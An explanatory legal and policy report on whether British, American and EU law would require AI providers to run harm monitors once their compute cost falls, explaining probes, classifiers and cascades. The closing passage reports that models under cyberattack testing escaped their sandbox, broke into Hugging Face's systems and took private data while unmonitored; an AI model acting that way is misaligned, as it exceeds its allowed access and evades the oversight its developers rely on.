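# What counts as reasonably practicable safety spending when monitoring AI outputs gets cheap

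## The legal test and the kinds of AI monitor

British health and safety law requires employers to control many risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". A precaution is reasonably practicable unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Because cost is part of the test, a precaution that was once too expensive to be required may become compulsory when its price falls, even if the statute has not changed.

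Providers of AI models, the companies that run the models for customers, now face that possibility with monitors. A monitor is an automated system that checks an AI model's inputs, outputs, reasoning or actions for signs of harm. A monitor that once needed a quarter as much computing power as the model it checked may now need about a hundredth. If the law did not require that monitor at the higher cost, whether it does now depends on a test from a 1949 case about a coal mine.

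### Edwards v National Coal Board

The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of all travelling roads, the underground passages miners used to get about. An owner who failed could escape liability only by proving that it had not been reasonably practicable to prevent the breach. In Edwards, a large piece of the side of a travelling road fell on a mineworker walking along it and killed him. The cause was a "glassy slant", a hard, slippery mass that does not bind to the material around it. This one was a fossilised tree, and no inspection could have found it.

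*The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing in English Negligence Law* (Gilles 2002) describes each side's argument. The plaintiff argued that the Board should have timbered the whole road, parts of which already had timber supports. The Board replied that nothing had pointed to the defect. It said that to guard against hidden faults it would have to prop or line every road in every mine, including the safe ones, which was an impossible burden. The trial judge agreed with the Board. On appeal, the plaintiff argued that cost was no excuse, so the court should not even hear evidence about it.

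The Court of Appeal accepted neither position. All three judges allowed that disproportionate cost could be a defence, but found that the Board had failed to prove it. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" was "a narrower term than 'physically possible'". The owner must weigh the amount of risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, and escapes liability by showing "a gross disproportion between them". The owner must do this before the accident. Asquith built on a 1938 case, Coltness Iron v Sharp, in which Lord Atkin had excused a mine owner for leaving a machine unguarded during a few minutes of repair. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight the cost should have.

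The Board lost because it lacked evidence. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017), a short case summary from a British advice organisation, the Board's officials had never considered whether they could support this road, although more than half of the existing roads had artificial support. The Board had taken over the nation's mines less than a year before the accident. Tucker LJ said that its defence might have succeeded if it had produced a plan for securing all the roads in order of priority, with proof that the work could not reasonably have reached this pit in time, but it produced no such plan.

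The judges disagreed about how much of the business to consider when weighing cost against risk. Asquith LJ thought all the Board's roads should count, since nobody could predict where a glassy slant would turn up. Tucker LJ looked first at the particular part of the mine, and then at the owner's obligations as a whole. Singleton LJ considered only the road where the man died, which was four hundred yards long and already secure along about half its length. An AI provider similarly has to decide whether to count the cost of monitoring all its traffic or only the part where the danger lies. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator, wants duty-holders (the people or companies legally required to control the risk) to assess the whole system first and then each location. The reason HSE gives in its guidelines for inspectors is that a measure too expensive to apply everywhere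 may still be reasonably practicable where the risk is high or the cost low.

### The test as a rule

Put as arithmetic, the law requires a precaution unless

cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor.

The cost is Asquith LJ's "sacrifice". The benefit is the reduction in risk from the precaution, expressed in money. The disproportion factor is how many times larger than the benefit the cost can be before the disproportion counts as gross, and it is always greater than one. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis the factor would be exactly one, and a company would adopt a measure only if the benefits outweighed the costs. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its new staff, explains that the legal test can make a measure compulsory even when its costs outweigh its benefits. Some critics object to this bias towards safety. The guide gives two extreme cases. Spending £1 million to spare five workers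 bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate. HSE has no formula for the factor between these extremes and expects duty-holders to argue for a figure from the circumstances. It holds, based on Tucker LJ's remark, that the factor should rise with the risk, but it concedes that no authoritative case settles the point.

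Suppose a monitor cost twenty times the value of the harm it prevented, and a provider could fairly call this grossly disproportionate. The monitor's compute then falls from a quarter of the model's to a hundredth, which divides the compute cost by 25. If compute was the whole cost and the cheaper monitor catches as much as the old one, the ratio drops from 20 to 0.8. The monitor now costs less than the harm it prevents, so under this rule the provider cannot justify leaving it out, whatever the disproportion factor. Both conditions may fail in practice, so cost and prevented harm each need a definition.

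Sacrifice means money, time or trouble. HSE counts the cost of installing, operating and maintaining a measure, along with any productivity lost as a direct result, such as when a new guard slows a machine down. For an AI provider, the equivalents would include engineers' time, the delay that a check adds to each answer, and the business lost when a monitor wrongly blocks a customer. Only costs necessary to the measure count, and the duty-holder must subtract any gains from it, such as the money a monitor saves the provider by catching stolen accounts. HSE does not consider whether the particular company can afford the measure, so a small provider gets no allowance for its size.

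The quantum of risk combines the likelihood and severity of a harm, and covers only the kinds of harm that the statute deals with. Under the main safety statute these are harms to health, safety and welfare, so the test counts the benefit of a monitor that stops a model from helping someone make a poison, but not of one that stops it from reproducing song lyrics. It is unclear whether unforeseeable harms count. HSE expects duty-holders to consider only hazards that are a reasonably foreseeable cause of harm. In Edwards, however, the trial judge had dismissed a separate negligence claim because the glassy slant was not foreseeable, and the Board still lost under the statute. Gilles concludes that the statutory defence arguably does not allow a plea that the harm was unforeseeable, only a plea that the precaution cost too much. A provider would therefore be unwise to rely only on the novelty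 of AI harms.

### The 1974 Act and the burden of proof

Parliament had used the words "reasonably practicable" in laws for particular workplaces well before Edwards, and the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* put them into duties that bind every employer. Under section 2, an employer must look after the health, safety and welfare of its staff at work, so far as is reasonably practicable. Section 3 requires an employer to conduct its undertaking so that, again so far as is reasonably practicable, it does not expose other people whom the work may affect to risks to their health or safety. Most of the people an AI model might harm are not the provider's staff, so section 3 fits better, if the Act applies to the provider's conduct at all. In a case against the Science Museum, the Court of Appeal held that "risk" in section 3 means the possibility of danger, so an employer can commit an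 offence under that section even if nobody is injured.

Under section 40 of the 1974 Act, where a prosecutor alleges that someone failed to do what was reasonably practicable, "it shall be for the accused to prove" that doing more was not reasonably practicable. This is unusual in criminal law, and in February 1975 a member of Parliament asked the government to put the burden back on the prosecution. The minister replied in writing that defendants in such cases will already have considered which precautions were practicable, because their statutory duty obliges them to (Hansard, *Health and safety breaches proof*, 1975). This reasoning matches the outcome in Edwards, where the Board had no evidence for its case because its officials had never considered which precautions were practicable. A provider that decides against a monitor needs a record of the computation, made before any accident.

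### ALARP and the three bands of risk

Engineers and risk specialists more often use the term ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". The Act's phrase, "so far as is reasonably practicable", describes how far the duty-holder must go, while ALARP describes the level of risk that remains afterwards. HSE applies the same tests to both, but legal documents must use the phrase in the relevant legislation.

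HSE also sorts risks into three bands. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* (COMAH refers to the rules on major accident hazards) says the scheme dates from a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. In 2001, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended it to hazards in general.

- **Unacceptable.** HSE rules out the activity whatever its benefits, unless the operator can bring the risk down or there are exceptional reasons to carry on. As a guide, the band begins at a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for a worker, and of 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public who has the risk imposed on him or her.
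- **Tolerable if ALARP.** People put up with the risk for the sake of the benefits, on condition that the duty-holder assesses it properly, keeps it as low as reasonably practicable and reviews it periodically.
- **Broadly acceptable.** The yearly risk of death is below about 1 in a million, and HSE would not usually press for more.

HSE has a separate guide figure for accidents that could kill many people at once. It proposes to treat a major industrial activity as intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills fifty or more people is above 1 in 5,000 per year. HSE devised this figure for large industrial sites and warns that it may not suit very different hazards.

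A duty-holder must take reasonably practicable precautions in the lowest band too, although the duty is often misread as applying only to the middle band. Fewer precautions pass the test in the lowest band because there is less risk to set against their cost. But a precaution that costs almost nothing can still pass, so a steep fall in the price of monitoring matters for low risks as well as high ones. HSE has archived the 2001 guidelines for inspectors and is reviewing them, but it stated in June 2025 that it did not intend to change the principles behind the three bands.

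### What a monitor does

A language model takes text as input and produces text as output. Many models first write out intermediate reasoning, and models that work as agents also take actions, such as running a program or sending an email. A monitor scores how likely some part of this material is to be harmful. When the score exceeds a threshold set by the provider, the provider's system may block the answer, halt the agent, log the case or send it on for a closer look. A lower threshold catches more harm but also causes more false alarms, in which the monitor flags harmless cases.

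Three kinds of monitor are in use, and human reviewers work alongside them.

An **activation probe** is a very small detector that uses the monitored model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes text. To build a probe, engineers run harmful and harmless examples through the model, record the activations, and fit a simple formula that tells the two groups apart. Often the formula just multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and compares the total with the threshold. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little work. But a probe fits only one model, so engineers must usually refit it when the model changes, and nobody can run it without access to the model's internals.

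A **classifier** is a separate model that engineers train to label text as harmful or harmless. It needs only the text, so the same classifier can monitor several models, and it is usually much smaller than the model it monitors. But it has to process all the text from scratch, which makes it more expensive than a probe. It also learns its categories from labelled examples, so engineers generally have to collect new examples and retrain it to cover a new kind of harm.

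A **reviewing model** is a general-purpose language model with written instructions to judge another model's work. It can follow a long chain of actions, take context into account and give reasons for its verdict. The provider can change what it looks for by rewriting the instructions. It may be as large as the model under review, in which case having it read everything that model does is expensive.

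In this report, "monitor" means an automated system, so a **human reviewer** is not one. Human reviewers are slow and expensive, and can check only a tiny share of a busy provider's traffic. Providers keep them for hard cases and serious decisions, such as closing an account or calling the police. Their wages are still part of the sacrifice, because every false alarm that reaches them takes up paid time.

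### Cascades and monitoring overhead

Providers can combine these checks in a cascade, where a cheap monitor screens everything and passes only the suspicious cases to a more expensive one. For example, a probe might screen all traffic, a model might review what the probe flags, and a person might review the few cases that still look serious.

Monitoring overhead, the usual measure of cost, is the compute a monitor uses as a percentage of the compute used by the model it watches. If flagged cases are about as long as the rest, the overhead of a cascade of two monitors is *a* + *pb*, where *a* is the overhead of the first monitor, *b* is the overhead the second would have if it checked everything, and *p* is the share of cases the first passes on. When *p* is small, the provider can have a more compute-intensive monitor judge the suspicious cases with little more overhead than the first monitor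 has alone.

The saving can reduce detection, because the second monitor checks only what the first one flags, and the cascade misses any harm that the first one lets through. Engineers therefore tend to set the first threshold low, which raises *p* and the cost, and use the later stages to clear the false alarms.

An overhead figure also means little without the coverage, which is the share of the provider's model use that the monitor checks. A provider can halve its monitoring bill by checking half its traffic, but the monitor then misses any harm in the other half, which reduces the benefit too. Overhead also excludes reviewers' wages, delays to customers and wrongly blocked requests, all of which count as money, time or trouble in Asquith LJ's computation.

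## Deciding which legal test applies

A monitor that is compulsory under one law may be optional under another, even when everyone agrees on the figures. For example, a monitor might cost a provider £3 million a year and prevent £1 million worth of harm a year, a ratio of 3. Under the British test, whether that ratio excuses the provider from running the monitor depends on the disproportion factor. Under ordinary American negligence law, the provider can leave the monitor out. Under the European Union's rules for high-risk AI systems, the cost may not count at all. The provider therefore first needs to find out which duty binds it. A company that sells in all three places may owe several duties at once, and must then run whatever monitoring the strictest one requires.

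### Whether the 1974 Act reaches AI providers

The 1974 Act sets objectives without prescribing how to achieve them, so it applies whatever technology an employer uses, including AI. HSE set out this position in January 2026, according to HSE Network's trade press article *A look at the HSE's regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). An employer whose use of AI affects health and safety at work must assess the risk and control it so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE says this should include cyber security threats.

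Section 2 therefore covers, for example, a warehouse operator whose AI system directs forklift trucks among its staff. If a monitor would catch dangerous instructions before they reached a truck, the operator must run it unless the cost is grossly disproportionate. This duty falls on the operator, as the employer, not on the company that supplied the model.

The supplier's position is less clear. Section 3 covers how a company conducts its undertaking, and running a model for paying customers is an undertaking on any ordinary reading. HSE also describes a duty-holder as the person or organisation that creates the risk, which would fit a provider whose model helped someone make a poison. But HSE describes its role in AI mostly in terms of work. It regulates AI that affects health and safety in the workplaces it polices, and AI in the design and supply of equipment for use at work. It also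 refers generally to its role in protecting "people and places", but doesn't say whether that includes a member of the public harmed at home after following a chatbot's advice. It is also unclear how far the Act applies to the many providers that run their models from abroad, because it is a law for Great Britain.

A provider that sells to businesses has less room for argument. Section 6 of the Act places duties on anyone who designs, manufactures, imports or supplies an article for use at work, again so far as is reasonably practicable. The government said in a written answer from 2022 or earlier, reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament, that section 6 applies to AI and machine learning software. The Act doesn't prescribe particular tests for such products, but the government's view was that suppliers must develop tests good enough to show that their product is safe.

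HSE plans to publish guidance during 2026/27 on how health and safety law applies to AI. Until then, a provider would be prudent to assume that section 3 covers physical harm its models cause in Britain. If it assumed otherwise and a court disagreed, it would have no computation to show, like the National Coal Board in Edwards.

### Lord Mance's objection

Even where the Act clearly applies, lawyers disagree about whether the disproportion has to be gross. In Baker v Quantum Clothing (2011), knitting industry workers who had lost some of their hearing sued their employers, partly under the Factories Act 1961, which required employers to make workplaces safe so far as was reasonably practicable. For much of the period in question, the noise in their factories was below the 90-decibel limit in an official 1972 code. The Supreme Court found for the employers by three to two. Lord Mance, in the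 majority, called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute, which in his view requires an employer simply to show that it did all that was reasonably practicable.

If he was right, a provider would have a good defence at a ratio of 3, whatever the level of risk. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) reports disagreement about whether the remark is binding. One argument that it isn't binding is that the majority also held that whether a workplace is "safe" depends on the knowledge and standards of the time, which arguably settled the claim without any ruling on disproportion. HSE still applies the test from Edwards.

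### The proposal to replace gross disproportion

In 2025 the government appointed the economist John Fingleton to lead a taskforce on nuclear regulation. His report attributes part of the high cost of British nuclear projects to safety measures out of proportion to the risk. According to the report, the nuclear industry in practice interprets gross disproportion differently depending on the level of risk. At the Basic Safety Level, which any new plant should at least meet, an operator can refuse a measure only if it costs at least ten times its benefit. At the Basic Safety Objective, a much lower level of risk at which inspectors normally stop pressing for more, the factor is one. On that scale, the £3 million monitor would be compulsory for a risk at the Basic Safety Level and optional for one at the Basic Safety Objective.

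Fingleton considers the case law inconsistent. He quotes an early judgment in which the test was only whether the precautions were "disproportionate to the risk involved", then later cases that required gross disproportion, then Lord Mance. He adds that other countries do not use the concept. He also wants operators to use cost-benefit analysis more, which requires them to know what ratio the law will accept.

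In Recommendation 8, he proposes that the government make regulations replacing gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate. A court would consider the nature of the hazard, its likelihood, the degree of harm and the number of people it might foreseeably affect. It would also consider the cost, time and difficulty of the measure, any relevant official guidance, and whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity. The last factor closely follows the Compensation Act 2006, which lets courts consider the same thing in negligence claims. Nail (2025), writing for the law firm Burges Salmon in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, describes the test as "substantively identical" to one the firm had proposed to the taskforce.

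For an AI provider, the reference to desirable activities could matter as much as the loss of the word "gross". A monitor that blocks bomb-making questions will also block some questions from chemistry students. Under the present test, the provider can count the lost business as part of its sacrifice. Under Fingleton's test, it could also argue that the monitor kept students from learning, which is a loss to them rather than to the provider. But the proposal sets no acceptable ratio. At a ratio of 3, the provider would probably win, but a court could still decide that a small chance of many deaths justified the expense.

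### What the government has done so far

The government accepted all 47 of Fingleton's recommendations in principle at the Budget in November 2025. On the same day it published *Ways of Working* (2025), interim guidance on ALARP for the nuclear industry. The guidance sets out an overarching principle and nine supporting ones, most of them about how operators and regulators should deal with each other, and introduces no new requirements. *Ways of Working* allows a well-reasoned case to rest on judgement and order-of-magnitude estimates where detailed analysis would be excessive, a point that is useful outside the nuclear industry. It also confirms that only the risk and sacrifice associated with the duty-holder's own business count towards compliance. Officials did not assess whether the guidance suits other sectors.

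In March 2026 the UK government followed with a fuller plan, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026). Ministers undertook to define the test in regulations under section 15 of the 1974 Act, to consult industry and trade unions by the summer, and to finalise any changes by the end of 2026. They also promised that their chosen option would not reduce protection for workers or the public. That promise is hard to reconcile with Recommendation 8. If cost no longer has to be grossly disproportionate to benefit before operators can omit a precaution, some precautions that are compulsory now will become optional, which could reduce protection unless operators were never taking them. The plan also swaps cost and benefit in the existing test, describing measures as required provided that the benefit is not grossly disproportionate to the cost.

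None of this has yet changed the legal test. The King's Speech in May 2026 announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill, but in July *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (39 Essex Chambers, 2026), an analysis by a set of barristers, found very little information about its contents. In September, *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported a think tank's finding that only 10 of the 47 recommendations had made significant progress. Some clarifications, including definitions of risk, were more than 90 days late. In November, *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (Bradstock, 2026) reported that the government still aimed to complete the whole programme by the end of 2027.

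It is also unclear whether a new definition would apply to AI. The government has talked about helping employers in the nuclear industry, which suggests that any regulations would cover only that industry. But the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" is the same in every sector, and 39 Essex Chambers think that Recommendation 8, if enacted, could affect all high-hazard industries under the 1974 Act. They add that Parliament may have to amend the Act, or create a new power in the Bill, to give the change a clear legal basis.

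Regulators may change how they enforce the law before the law itself changes. In July 2026, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which inspects nuclear sites, proposed new principles for its inspectors. The draft (ONR, 2026) would replace the Basic Safety Objectives with "Regulatory Focus Levels", and inspectors should not seek further improvements once a site meets them. For members of the public near a site, the level would rise from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts of radiation a year. The legal duty would still apply below the new level, but inspectors would be less likely to ask about it.

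### The case for keeping the bias towards safety

One reason to require more than a simple balance is that the duty-holder usually does the calculation. A provider knows what a monitor costs but knows much less about the harm it would prevent, particularly if that harm is rare and severe. The provider also saves money whenever it underestimates the harm. If the true benefit were three times the estimate, the £3 million monitor would be worth its cost. A disproportion factor above one leaves a margin for such errors.

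The costs and the harm also fall on different people. The provider saves £3 million by leaving the monitor out, while the people who might be hurt often have no say and receive none of the saving. A plain cost-benefit test treats a pound saved by the company as equal to a pound's worth of injury to somebody else. Asquith LJ's test gives the injury more weight. He set it out in a 1949 case about mineworkers, who had little more control over the mine roof than a stranger has over a provider's monitors.

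Fingleton's examples do not clearly support a change in the test. In one, inspectors reviewing a reactor design already in use abroad suggested alternatives for moving spent fuel, including a ramp that would have needed a structure 230 metres long. Fingleton calls the alternatives "grossly disproportionate", and the regulator eventually accepted the original design. In another, the designers added expensive air filters that made a negligible difference to safety. The existing test already excused the operators from measures like these, so the fault was in how people applied it. His evidence that operators give way because arguing with the regulator takes more effort also suggests that the fault lies in how the test is applied.

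Other evidence on whether regulators overreach is mixed. In ONR's own 2024 survey, which had 150 responses, 72% of stakeholders agreed that it acts proportionately, though licensed operators may hesitate to criticise their inspector. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex argue in *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (Policy Brief, 2026) that the push for nuclear deregulation rests on assumption and plays down safety risks.

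The best argument against gross disproportion is that money spent on a precaution costing ten times its benefit could prevent more harm elsewhere. A provider that spends £3 million on a monitor whose benefit is valued at £1 million may have less to spend on securing its models against theft. But the 1974 Act does not let a duty-holder drop one reasonably practicable precaution because another would be better value, and a company that saves the £3 million need not spend it on safety at all. For now, a provider subject to the Act should use gross disproportion, because that is the test HSE applies. It can also record the result under plain proportionality to see whether a change in the law would alter its decision.

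### Negligence and the Hand formula in the United States

The United States has no general counterpart to section 3. An injured person there usually sues in negligence, a branch of state law, and must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and so caused the injury. The best-known formula for reasonable care comes from United States v Carroll Towing (1947), a federal shipping case decided two years before Edwards.

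In January 1944, the barge Anna C was tied up at a pier in New York harbour, loaded with flour. A tug's crew adjusted the mooring lines to get at another barge, and the Anna C broke away with several others. It drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it, and it sank. The barge's attendant had been ashore since the previous afternoon. If he had been aboard, he could have called for help, and nearby tugs could probably have kept the barge afloat. The question was whether the barge's owner was partly at fault for leaving it unattended.

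Judge Learned Hand answered it with three quantities: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner was at fault if

B < P × L.

The harbour was crowded with wartime traffic and the days were short, so work on the moorings was likely to be hurried. Hand held that it was fair to require an attendant on board during daylight working hours, unless he had an excuse for being away. The owner therefore had to bear part of the loss.

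When a precaution removes only part of a risk, its cost under the Hand formula should be compared with the harm it prevents, not with the total expected harm. Suppose a provider's model causes expected harm of £4 million a year, and a monitor costing £3 million would prevent a quarter of it. The monitor would prevent only £1 million of harm, so the provider can leave it out. Comparing its cost with the full £4 million would wrongly make it look compulsory. The formula requires a precaution only when it costs less than the harm it prevents, which amounts to a disproportion factor of exactly one.

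American courts seldom put numbers into the Hand formula. Judges normally tell juries to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done, and lawyers use the formula mainly to explain that idea. Hand wrote in Moisan v Loftus (1949) that the burden of taking care was the only one of the three quantities that could ever be estimated in numbers, and often even that could not. A jury could therefore find a provider negligent at a ratio of 3, especially after a death. The provider may also face claims other than negligence. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother whose son had died to pursue both negligence and product liability claims against Character.AI, a companion chatbot company.

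### State AI laws

California and New York have each passed a law on the most capable AI models, but neither law creates a general duty of care. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its fullest requirements to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of compute. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state.

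An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that would drop the ban and bring the text close to California's enacted law. The amended law is due to apply from 1 January 2027.

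These laws can still make a monitor compulsory. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it has published, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. A developer that commits in its framework to monitoring all traffic for help with biological weapons must do so whether the ratio is 3 or 30, until it amends the framework and publishes its reasons. SB 53 does not require this monitoring if the framework leaves it out. Developers therefore have some reason to promise less, although an injured person's lawyer could use a thin framework as evidence of carelessness in a negligence claim.

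### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, and for general-purpose models. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks until those that remain are "acceptable". The wording on how far the provider must reduce the risks changed during the legislative process.

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed that providers should eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, argued that this was unworkable if read narrowly, because a provider can nearly always add another test or check and so would have no point at which to stop. They preferred a standard of reasonableness that, like ALARP, lets a provider weigh the cost of a measure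 against the risk it removes, and they welcomed European Parliament amendments that moved in that direction. They also wanted regulators and affected people to help judge which risks are acceptable, because a provider judging alone might favour its own interests.

The same problem had already come up in EU rules on medical devices, which also require manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Under the 2017 regulation, this means as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. A manufacturer can therefore leave out a safety feature that would make the device less useful to patients. The regulation's explanation of the phrase does not mention the manufacturer's costs.

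The final AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible". The Parliament had also wanted the remaining risk to be "reasonably judged" acceptable, but the final text omits the word "reasonably". Read literally, the final text is closer to the Commission's proposal than to ALARP. On that reading, a provider can't use cost to justify omitting a monitor with a ratio of 3, because the monitor is technically feasible.

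A provider has two replies. First, Article 9 covers only risks that it can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information, and an extravagant measure may not be reasonable. Second, the article treats design separately from control measures for the risks that remain, which the provider must adopt "where appropriate". A monitor that watches a finished system looks more like a control measure, and "appropriate" leaves some room to consider cost. No court decision supports either reply, and a provider would be unwise to rely on them when the monitor is cheap. Providers do have time to prepare, because in 2026 the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone Article 9 from August 2026 to December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

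### General-purpose models with systemic risk

Article 55 matters more to the largest AI companies. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that the most capable models could pose to the EU as a whole. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

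Article 55 does not specify how much mitigation is enough. The closest guidance is in Article 56, on codes of practice, which requires measures to be proportionate to the risks and to take account of their severity and probability. EU officials have similarly explained proportionality as matching the depth of a provider's assessment and documentation to the size of the risk. That explanation sets no ratio of cost to benefit at which a provider is excused from a measure. Unlike the Hand formula, Article 55 therefore does not settle whether a provider must take a measure that costs three times its benefit. A regulator would first want to know whether the £1 million benefit came from preventing a million small losses or a slight chance of a catastrophe.

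The Commission's own obligations can make cost relevant. The Commission can ask a provider to adopt mitigation measures when an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk. Like any EU institution, it must then choose the least burdensome effective measure, and the disadvantages must not be disproportionate to the aim. A provider told to run a £3 million monitor could answer that a £300,000 one would work as well, but it would find it much harder to argue that it should run none.

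### The new Product Liability Directive

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a person who suffers injury, property damage or loss of data because of a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product.

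The directive therefore makes the provider pay for some of the harm that a monitor would have prevented, but it doesn't require anyone to run one. Even if the provider had to pay for all of that harm, leaving out the £3 million monitor would cost £1 million a year in compensation and still save £2 million. The directive gives a provider a financial reason to install the monitor only when the monitor costs less than the compensation it would avoid.

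Cheaper monitors could also change what counts as a defect. Once most providers run a monitor at little cost, a court may conclude that people are entitled to expect one. One rival's monitor does not make a provider liable, since a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. Where technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume one if the claimant shows that it is likely. A third party's contribution to the harm, such as a malicious user's, does not reduce the provider's liability.

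### The same monitor under each test

The choice between gross disproportion, plain proportionality and the Hand formula matters only while a monitor costs more than the harm it prevents. For example, the three tests give different results for a monitor that costs £3 million and prevents £1 million of harm.

| Test | How cost counts | Cost 3, benefit 1 |
|---|---|---|
| British gross disproportion | Excuses the provider only above the disproportion factor | Required if the factor is 3 or more |
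| Fingleton's proportionality test (not law) | One of several considerations | Probably not required |
| US negligence, Hand formula | Excuses the provider once it exceeds the benefit | Not required |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No cost test | Required only if the provider's own framework promises it |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Not mentioned; may enter through "reasonably" and "appropriate" | Required on a literal reading |
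| EU AI Act, Article 55 | No set ratio; measures proportionate to the risk | Depends on severity and probability |
| EU Product Liability Directive | No cost test; the provider pays for harm from defects | Not required, but the provider may owe compensation |

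## Finding out what monitoring is already good practice

A British safety inspector usually starts by comparing a company's precautions with relevant good practice, meaning the precautions that HSE already accepts as meeting the standard for that hazard. If HSE has accepted a monitor as good practice, a provider has to run it or do something at least as effective, and normally can't refuse because the cost is 3, or even 20, times the benefit. A provider therefore needs to know what counts as good practice before it compares costs and benefits.

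As of December 2026, no regulator appears to have accepted a particular AI monitor in this way. But OpenAI has described its monitoring in some detail, and standards now being drafted could require something similar from its competitors.

### The rule on relevant good practice

HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) defines good practice as standards that HSE has "judged and recognised" as satisfying the law when a duty-holder applies them properly to a relevant case. HSE expects duty-holders to follow good practice as a minimum. Best practice usually means a standard above what the law demands.

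A duty-holder who follows good practice can skip most of the computation that Edwards requires, because the people who established the practice have already weighed the risk against the cost. Following good practice can also help in court, as it did for the employers in Baker v Quantum Clothing, who had kept to the official noise limit.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* does not let a company use a cost benefit analysis to argue against relevant good practice unless it shows "unequivocally" that its alternative is at least as effective. Suppose HSE had accepted activation probes on all traffic as good practice for models that can help someone make a poison. A provider that calculated a cost-to-benefit ratio of 20 would still have to run the probes, or prove that another monitor, such as a classifier, caught at least as much.

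New installations must meet current good practice. Existing ones must adopt it only so far as is reasonably practicable, since refitting them can be expensive. If HSE treated each new model as a new installation, AI providers would benefit little from this concession, because they replace their models every few months.

In high-hazard situations, where one event could harm many people, good practice alone may not be enough. If existing practice only partly covers the risk, HSE expects the duty-holder to follow the part that applies, look for other ways to reduce the risk, and adopt any that are reasonably practicable. HSE also gives more weight to sound engineering than to arguments that a failure is improbable. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon arguably poses this kind of hazard, so its provider could not assume that copying other companies' monitors was enough.

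### Who can establish good practice

The strongest source of good practice is an Approved Code of Practice. A company that follows the code has done enough to comply with the law on the matters the code covers. If a prosecutor proves that a company did not follow the relevant part of the code, the court will find the company at fault unless it shows that it complied with the law in some other way. HSE's ordinary guidance is also a recognised source.

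HSE may also recognise guidance from other government departments, standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and guidance agreed by a trade federation or professional institution. Even an unwritten practice can qualify if it is well defined and firmly established in an industry. HSE decides what counts as good practice through discussion with employers, trade unions, suppliers and others, and aims for consensus.

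HSE will recognise a practice as good practice only if it takes account of the risk, the costs and benefits, and what is technically feasible, and makes clear where it applies. HSE also wants the practice to remove hazards or control them at source where possible, and to rely as little as possible on procedures that people have to carry out.

A practice does not meet the legal standard just because a whole industry follows it. HSE warns that a universal practice "may not necessarily be good practice" and may leave the risk too high. If every AI company left its internal tests unmonitored, none could use the others' behaviour as a defence. An American court took a similar view in The T.J. Hooper (1932), a case about tugs without working radios.

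Treating the standard of a few unusually careful companies as binding on everyone is also a mistake, one that HSE lists among its "fallacies" about ALARP. A company may exceed good practice because of an agreement with its staff, for example, or because it wants to be the best in its field. HSE tells its inspectors not to enforce such a standard until HSE has evaluated and recognised it, and allows the company to return to the accepted level.

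### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's monitoring is the best documented in the industry, largely because of an incident in which the relevant monitors were not running. In July 2026 the company was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models escaped their isolated test environment, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its public models.

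OpenAI already monitored many of its largest runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and most internal use of coding agents. But as OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains, it had concentrated on what it considered the highest-risk work. It did not monitor every case in which a model used tools, such as a program for running code. None of the monitors that read a model's reasoning ran on the evaluations that led to the breach.

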